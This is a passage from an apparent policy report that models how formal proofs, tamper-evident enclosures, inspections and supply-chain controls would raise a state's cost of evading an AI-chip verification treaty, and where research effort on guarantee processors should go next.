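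Inspection can also replace a strong enclosure. If the chips have only cheap seals, the physical attack still costs 20 in money, but the risk of detection adds 1,000. Assurance stays at 800 as long as the software is proved. This combination could be deployed sooner than one that needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, but it works only against a state that cares about being caught.

It can also fail against a covert state. If the state can open sealed chips without leaving a trace, it no longer risks detection, and assurance falls to 20, or to 550 with a strong enclosure. If the state can sabotage the factory without being caught, assurance is at most 400, however good the seals are. A flaw in code that the proof doesn't cover would also give the state a route that inspectors can't see.

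Inspection does very little to protect a secret that can be stolen by opening one chip. If 300 random inspections have a 0.15 percent chance of finding the one opened chip among 100,000, a $2 billion penalty adds only $3 million to the expected cost of stealing the weights.

Unlike checking seals, checking the work itself can reduce what proof adds. Cankaya's random reruns of AI jobs could expose cheating however the state had defeated the device. Suppose these reruns have a 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, independently of the other inspections. A software attack on an unproved device then costs the state 20 in money and carries a risk worth 800. Assurance is 820 without proof and 1,440 with it, so proof adds 620. When inspectors check only seals and chips, assurance is 20 without proof and 800 with it, so proof adds 780.

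Proof still adds 620, which is a lot, but a flaw in the software is no longer a disaster. Cankaya's approach therefore makes an agreement depend much less on proof, provided that the reruns work and the state cannot hide jobs from them.

### Changing the assumptions

The result for 100,000 chips depends most on the costs of the routes that proof doesn't affect. The table below changes one cost at a time, with all three measures in place and no inspection.

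| Changed assumption | Assurance without proof | Assurance with proof | Gain from proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 400 | 380 |
| Opening each enclosure costs $100 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Opening each enclosure costs $500 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Sabotage costs 30 despite the controls | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Sabotage costs 600 | 20 | 550 | 530 |
| Attacking unproved software costs 2 | 2 | 400 | 398 |
| Attacking unproved software costs 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

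The basic example is less optimistic than Aarne and Petrie about oversight of production, because it makes sabotage the cheapest route once all three measures are in place. If they are right, the row with sabotage at 600 is more accurate, and proof is worth more. If the monitored state hosts the factory, the row with sabotage at 30 may be more realistic.

Cheaper ways of finding software flaws, including AI tools, strengthen the case for proof but add little to its dollar value. If they reduced the cost of attacking unproved software from 20 to 2, the gain from proof would rise only from 380 to 398. Devices without a proof would be affected more, because defeating them would cost a tenth as much.

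So far the example has assumed that everyone knows what an attack on unproved software would cost, but in practice the designers don't know which flaws they have missed. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) models careful software engineering as both raising the attacker's cost and reducing the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities, and a proof does both. Suppose there is an even chance that the unproved software contains a flaw that costs $2 million to find, and otherwise it contains none that costs less than $400 million. Average assurance is then about $200 million, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty would probably worry more about the 50% chance that its rival could escape for $2 million.

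The model also leaves out a fourth route, using chips that have no guarantee processor. If a state can buy them secretly for $30,000 each, 1,000 chips cost $30 million. That is less than the $55 million cost of opening 1,000 enclosures, so proof adds only $10 million to the state's costs instead of $35 million. Below about 670 chips, buying is cheaper even than exploiting the unproved software, and proof adds nothing. Above 2,000 chips, opening enclosures is cheaper than buying. This route doesn't help a state steal AI model weights, since new chips wouldn't contain them.

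A state that already has hidden chips doesn't have to pay for them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

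Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI projects need less computing power. A state that has hidden 10,000 chips can ignore the guarantee processor completely if a forbidden project needs only 10,000, but if the project needs 100,000, the state has only a tenth of the chips it needs.

### Where the next effort should go

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of a tamper-evident version of flexHEG into four projects, and estimate the labour for each part.

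| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips | 2 to 10 |
| Analyse existing processors | 2 to 4 |
| Design an open guarantee processor | 10 to 40 |
| Create a language for recording AI jobs and a system for checking the records | About 20 |
| Translate existing AI programs into that language | About 4 |
| Write checks for basic rules | 4 |
| Explore more sophisticated rules | 10 or more |

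The total is at least 52 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts, and the enclosure accounts for only 2 to 10 of them. These figures don't show how to divide effort between the enclosure and the processor, because they measure only the labour of building each part. The model suggests spending on whichever part would be cheapest to attack. On current evidence that is probably the hardware, because researchers have broken commercial server processors cheaply.

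The estimate of 2 to 10 person-years also leaves out an enclosure that could stop a state from tampering openly. It covers only seals, locks and cameras that record tampering, which help against a state that tampers secretly. Petrie and Aarne give the enclosure a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. This seems too optimistic for a treaty, since a company protecting its own weights usually has to worry only about outsiders. Companies that place their models in other people's data centres have a problem closer to the treaty's, but they may accept protection that a state could overcome.

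Designing the enclosure is a small part of its cost. If it added 5 percent to the price of a $30,000 chip, enclosing 100,000 chips would cost $150 million. A 40-person-year processor project would cost $12 million if each person-year cost $300,000, and a proof on the scale of seL4's would add perhaps $6 million. The states pay for the proof once, whether they make 100,000 processors or 10 million. The proof can therefore be a good investment for a large fleet even if the enclosure has only a modest chance of being strong enough for the proof to matter.

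The best use of the next few million dollars is probably to test how much it costs to open an enclosure. Suppose the states don't know whether it costs $100 or $5,000 a chip. At $100, proof adds 40 and supply-chain control adds 30, so spending hundreds of millions on the supply chain would make little sense until somebody built a better enclosure. At $5,000, proof adds 380 and supply-chain control adds 370. A test that distinguished these cases would change the estimated value of every other measure.

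Work on the processor still shouldn't wait for the result. The processor is the longest project on the list, and its designers have to keep the code small and simple from the start if they want to prove it correct later. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting all the projects at a modest size, partly in parallel, and expanding those that turn out to need more work or could make the best use of it.

Böhme and Moore offer some support for starting small. In their model, a defender who is moderately unsure which attack is cheapest does best by installing 9 defences and adding others as attacks reveal the weak points, which gives a 53 percent return on its security spending. A defender with only one chance to invest installs 12 and gets a 31 percent return. But starting small depends on noticing attacks and being able to respond. If a state acts covertly, its rivals may never notice a successful attack,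 and they can't repair a circuit after the factory has made it.

The first proofs should therefore cover the processor's logic and its permanent startup code, because nobody can change them later. Proofs of the remaining firmware can follow in updates, as long as the mechanism that accepts updates is already sound.

Some of the next effort should also go into measures outside the device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends near-term investment in on-chip metering, proof-of-training protocols, flexHEG-based claims, and licences built into the hardware. All four mechanisms concern chips that carry the mechanism or whose owners submit to checks. Koopmanschap and Barten find the same emphasis in the eight treaty proposals they compare, which pay less attention to finding hidden chips or controlling new ones.

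Older chips make this more urgent. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new AI chips with a built-in guarantee processor would displace older chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work on building it in. Until then, a state could do serious work on older chips, which have no guarantee processor to defeat. Retrofitted devices, seals and a registry of existing chips would do more to prevent this than a better proof.
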